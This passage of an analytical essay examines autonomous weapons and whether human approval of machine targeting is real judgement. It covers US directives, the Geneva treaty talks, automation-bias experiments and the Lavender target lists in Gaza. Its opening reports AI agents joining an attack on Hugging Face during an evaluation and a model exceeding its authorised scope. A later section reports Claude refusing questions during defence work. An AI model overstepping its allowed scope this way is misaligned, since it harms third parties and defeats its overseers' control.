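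Those results would apply only to farmers like the ones in the recordings, which may not include anyone digging during a flood. They would also apply only to the version that the engineers tested, and compression alone reduced Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance by three quarters. Behaviour outside the tested conditions is a practical worry. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that a later model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

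This second view is right about trained models but overstates how open written rules were to inspection. Arkin's constraints depended on a perceptual system that engineers would also have had to test by sampling. Armies, too, can only sample soldiers' behaviour. They can ask a soldier why he fired, and a language model will also give an explanation if asked. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva caution that the model's explanation may only rationalise a verdict it has already reached. Soldiers rationalise too, though investigators have much more experience of questioning them.

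The evidence suggests that a machine without a complete moral code can respond sensibly to a case nobody listed, but it does not yet support letting a trained model decide whom to kill. Even the best model in *WARBENCH* broke the law in 8 per cent of the instances where a constraint applied, and it was reading written descriptions in which someone had already picked out most of the relevant facts.

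An army could use written rules and trained models together so that the mistakes of each do less harm. Written limits would determine where, when and at whom the gun may fire, and a trained model could stop it from firing within those limits but could never extend them. The farmers would live if the model recognised the flood, and otherwise would be no worse off than under the written rule alone, unless the army had trusted the model enough to put guns on roads where it would otherwise have posted a sentry.

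## Whether a human who approves the machine's choice still exercises judgement

An army that doesn't want a machine to decide alone can have a person approve each attack. The software would draw a box around the man digging at the roadside, show an officer its score of 0.96 and wait for her to press a button. She might watch him for ten minutes and notice the pipe, or she might just see the score and press the button. Either way, the army could truthfully say that a human had approved the attack.

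### What governments require

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, sets American policy. It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive does not specify a level, and a 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. People can meet the requirement without approving each attack, by judging how, when, where and why to use the weapon. This is close to Heller and Baker's idea of a decision made in advance. Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

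The directive's more specific requirements are procedural. Senior officials must approve the autonomous weapons it covers before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt an operator for instructions. That rule would not have saved the farmers after the flood, because the gun fired inside its fence and during the intended hours.

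The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, the Pentagon must then review it every year. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems. He also worried that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by late November, so the 2023 text is apparently still current.

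Other governments use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's requirement of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". The wording can matter because a person can exercise judgement hours before an attack, whereas the states that ask for control usually want someone who can still affect what the weapon does. On the night of the flood, the sleeping colonel had exercised judgement but could not have stopped the gun. None of these phrases specifies how long an officer must look at a recommendation before approving it, or what else she must look at.

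American targeting doctrine anticipates systems that would act without human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the revised text, humans currently initiate actions, but in future systems AI may initiate them while humans monitor, and the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, notes that the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control.

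The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the Pentagon was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But monitoring is a much weaker safeguard than approval. If the officer at the roadside is distracted for a minute, a system that needs her approval will not fire, but one that she only monitors may shoot the farmer.

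### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. In 2021, it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies could use the weapons, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time. The roadside gun would be illegal under these rules because it targets people. The fighters in the closed airspace might be legal if they attacked only military aircraft and someone could recall them.

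States have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2025 the treaty's expert group was discussing a draft that referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined "judgement", the word the Americans favour, with "control", the word many of their critics favour. In September 2026 the group reached consensus on elements for a possible instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

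The convention's review conference in November did not settle that either. According to Anews, the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop the instrument, and they are to recommend its legal form in 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Anews quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remains possible. The ICRC regretted what it called a missed opportunity.

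Most states support a treaty, and in October 163 of them backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block progress, and Anews reports that the United States and Russia were among those that opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Opponents say existing humanitarian law is adequate, while supporters want specific obligations. The UN human rights office has backed the supporters, citing doubts about accountability and about whether machines can make the assessments the law requires. It has also warned that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals.

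Existing law already applies, as opponents of a new instrument say, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. But it doesn't settle whether an officer who reads a machine's score has verified the target. A new instrument could settle that. Countries that cannot agree within the convention could negotiate in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, though a treaty would not bind the armies of the main military powers if they refused to join.

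### Anthropic's refusal

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to remove contractual safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March 2026 the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation barred its products from defence contracts.

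Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The Washington majority accepted the department's fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought the law did not require bad intent by the company, but the dissenting judge disagreed. Anthropic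 asked the full court to rehear the case in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had still not decided two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree. The second designation stands until the court rules otherwise.

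The judges interpreted procurement law and constitutional rights, so their rulings do not settle the ethics of autonomous weapons. But the department's argument does bear on human approval. Leveringhaus values a soldier's power to refuse to kill, while the department treats refusal by a supplier or its software as a danger to troops. That concern is reasonable, since software that stopped working halfway through a rescue could get people killed, and a company's terms of use are no substitute for judgement about a man at a roadside. But if the department will not accept refusals from the software or its maker, the person who approves each attack must be able to refuse.

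### How readily people defer

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, could make the person who approves its choices a poor safeguard. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for this bias with simulated drone strikes. More than 500 people took part, students in one experiment and people recruited online in another. They saw a rapid series of photographs, each with a symbol that marked the target as an enemy or a civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which kind of target it showed and decide whether to fire a missile. They could change their minds after a robot gave its opinion.

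The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, and it disagreed with them at random. Participants still reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, about two-thirds of them in the larger experiment. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but after the robot's bad advice their final answers were right only about half the time.

It can be right to give way to a machine. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and an independent adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the adviser is right in about 79 per cent of cases (0.27 ÷ 0.34), so the person should usually give way. If the adviser is guessing, it is right in 30 per cent of disagreements (0.15 ÷ 0.5), and the person should usually stand firm. The participants gave way to an adviser that was guessing. An officer could make the same mistake for years if nobody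 told her afterwards which of the people killed had been civilians.

Michael Horowitz, who had helped to revise the US directive, and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to defer to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. How people used the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. If soldiers show the same pattern, a short course on a new targeting system could make them trust it more than they should.

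The timing of advice may matter too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced their accuracy, especially when they received it before making their own judgement. An army could have the officer record her own assessment before she sees the software's score. This would probably help but would not be enough, because Holbrook's participants also decided before they heard from the robot.

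None of these experiments tested soldiers who were deciding whether to kill real people, but an accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests that trained crews can be vulnerable too. An American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage it. They fired, and both of the jet's crew died. The Patriot is a weapon, not a decision-support system, but its crew, much like an officer with a score on her screen, had to accept or reject a classification that they had little time to check.

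### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known claims about approval in a real war concern Lavender, a decision-support system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Lavender produced names and people carried out the attacks, so it was not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent correct, and then let officers treat the system's output almost as an order.

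One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. According to the sources, the army also permitted attacks that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander.

The army denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed the proportionality of each strike. The New York Times later reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after that day's attack but said that it had followed the law.

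The accounts conflict most directly on what the human review involved. The six insiders' similar descriptions are substantial evidence, but the insiders are anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. A rule requiring analysts to check each target independently does not show that they did. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected could settle much of the disagreement, but the army has not published them.

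If the officers' figures are right, a list of that size was usable because the review was so fast. One person who spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes a name, it would take more than 12,000 hours, or nearly six working years. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. A reviewer who checked only that the target was a man would catch the women among them but none of the men. Similarly, an officer who checked only the digger's sex would approve the killing of nearly every farmer.

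Other armies have also been adopting decision-support software. In 2025 NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir. A Romanian report, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relays Al Jazeera's claim that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If they did, they may have used it for something other than choosing targets. In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools for targeting and decision support, which its chief AI officer said would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

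American auditors have found gaps in the oversight of such projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials who worked on ten military AI projects, with tasks that included identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Ten projects out of more than 300 may not be typical, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an army may not notice that a system has become less accurate or that its users have stopped questioning it.

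Rules about autonomous weapons may not cover software that lists targets for people to approve. The US directive applies to weapon systems, so software that only compiles a list of names falls outside it, and the Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system, which would close part of the gap. Approving each name in 20 seconds may leave as little room for judgement as using a weapon that needs no approval, even though the law and most official policies treat the two very differently.

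### What makes approval a decision

The officer can't decide anything about the digger without time to form her own view. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025) argue that moral decisions depend on the human capacity to hesitate, and that people who work with automated weapons may lose that capacity. General Murray's hypothetical operator has 0.6 seconds for each robot in a swarm, which is too little time to hesitate usefully. But more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The people who watched Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul had eight hours and still mistook what they saw for evidence of a bomb.

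She also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. If she sees only the score and the section of video that the software selected, she can hardly discover what it missed. She might see the boy with the other end of the pipe in the rest of the camera's view, and she might learn about the flood by calling the village.

Agreement between several sources is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gunners confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

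To use invented numbers, if three sources each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. But if, 5 per cent of the time, a false warning led everyone to see the enemy in any movement on the hillside, all three would be wrong together at least 50 times in 1,000. An officer who compares a machine's score with an intelligence report has the same problem if the machine used that report to calculate the score.

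Ramos thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He still wants a human to make every lethal decision in close ground combat, because computers calculate probabilities without judging what people intend. His own case doesn't fit that conclusion well, since a human with good information made the mistake. It is better evidence about responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and he could truthfully say so because he had been free to decide otherwise.

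An officer who approves the machine's choice makes a decision only if she can also refuse. Her refusal has to stop the attack, at least until someone with more information has reviewed it, and refusing must not be much harder than approving. If she can approve with one click but has to write a page to refuse, or if her commander ranks officers by the number of targets they process, she will learn to approve. One of Abraham's sources said that superiors constantly pressed his unit for more targets. Kelman's account of authorisation and routine suggests how an officer under that pressure could stop thinking of the approvals as her own decisions.

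When such an approver gets something wrong, they may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and it describes a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An army that required approval under these conditions would always have someone to court-martial, even though that person might have had only 20 seconds to decide, no other information and no practical way to refuse.

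An army could test whether its officers are really deciding by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures they check. A high approval rate alone wouldn't show that officers had stopped exercising judgement, because the software might be right nearly every time. But if they approved 48 of 50 wrong recommendations to strike farmers, their approval would be almost worthless as a safeguard, whatever the army's policy required.

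### When the reviewer adds mistakes

A person can meet all of these conditions and still make the outcome worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of those tasks resembled war, but the same problem could easily arise at the roadside.

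Suppose the software recommends firing at 1,000 men, of whom 900 are burying bombs and 100 are farmers. A reviewer rejects the recommendation for 30 per cent of the farmers and 5 per cent of the bombers. She saves 30 farmers but lets 45 bombers go, which raises the total number of mistakes from 100 to 115.

The total counts both kinds of mistake equally. Most people would think it worse to kill a farmer than to miss a bomber, especially if a patrol could dig up the bomb in the morning. But with better software, the reviewer would let more bombers go for each farmer she saved. If only ten of the 1,000 men were farmers, she would save three of them and let about 50 bombers go. Some of their bombs might kill soldiers or villagers before anyone found them.

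Much also depends on whether she can only block attacks or can order them too. A reviewer who can only block attacks cannot directly kill a farmer whom the software would have spared. Suppose she could also order attacks on people the software had spared, including 20,000 farmers. If she wrongly ordered attacks on one in 500 of those farmers, she would kill 40, more than the 30 she saved. This is a good reason to let one person stop an attack but require more than one to overrule the software and fire, as Arkin's design did.

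Her presence can do harm even if she only blocks attacks. Engineers may accept a less accurate detector because they expect her to catch its mistakes, while she may approve its recommendations because she assumes they have tested it. If the army lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 because it was relying on her review, and she behaved like the participants in Holbrook's experiments, more farmers would die than if the army had never added her.

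These objections are strongest where the reviewer does the same task as the software. If the software is much better than she is at telling an artillery shell from a drainpipe on a thermal camera, she should usually accept its result, and asking her to check it may add little except delay. But the software has not been given the task of deciding whether digging inside the fence is still a reason to shoot someone now that the river has flooded. An army that wants her judgement would have to ask her to decide that, and give her the time and the telephone she would need to do so.
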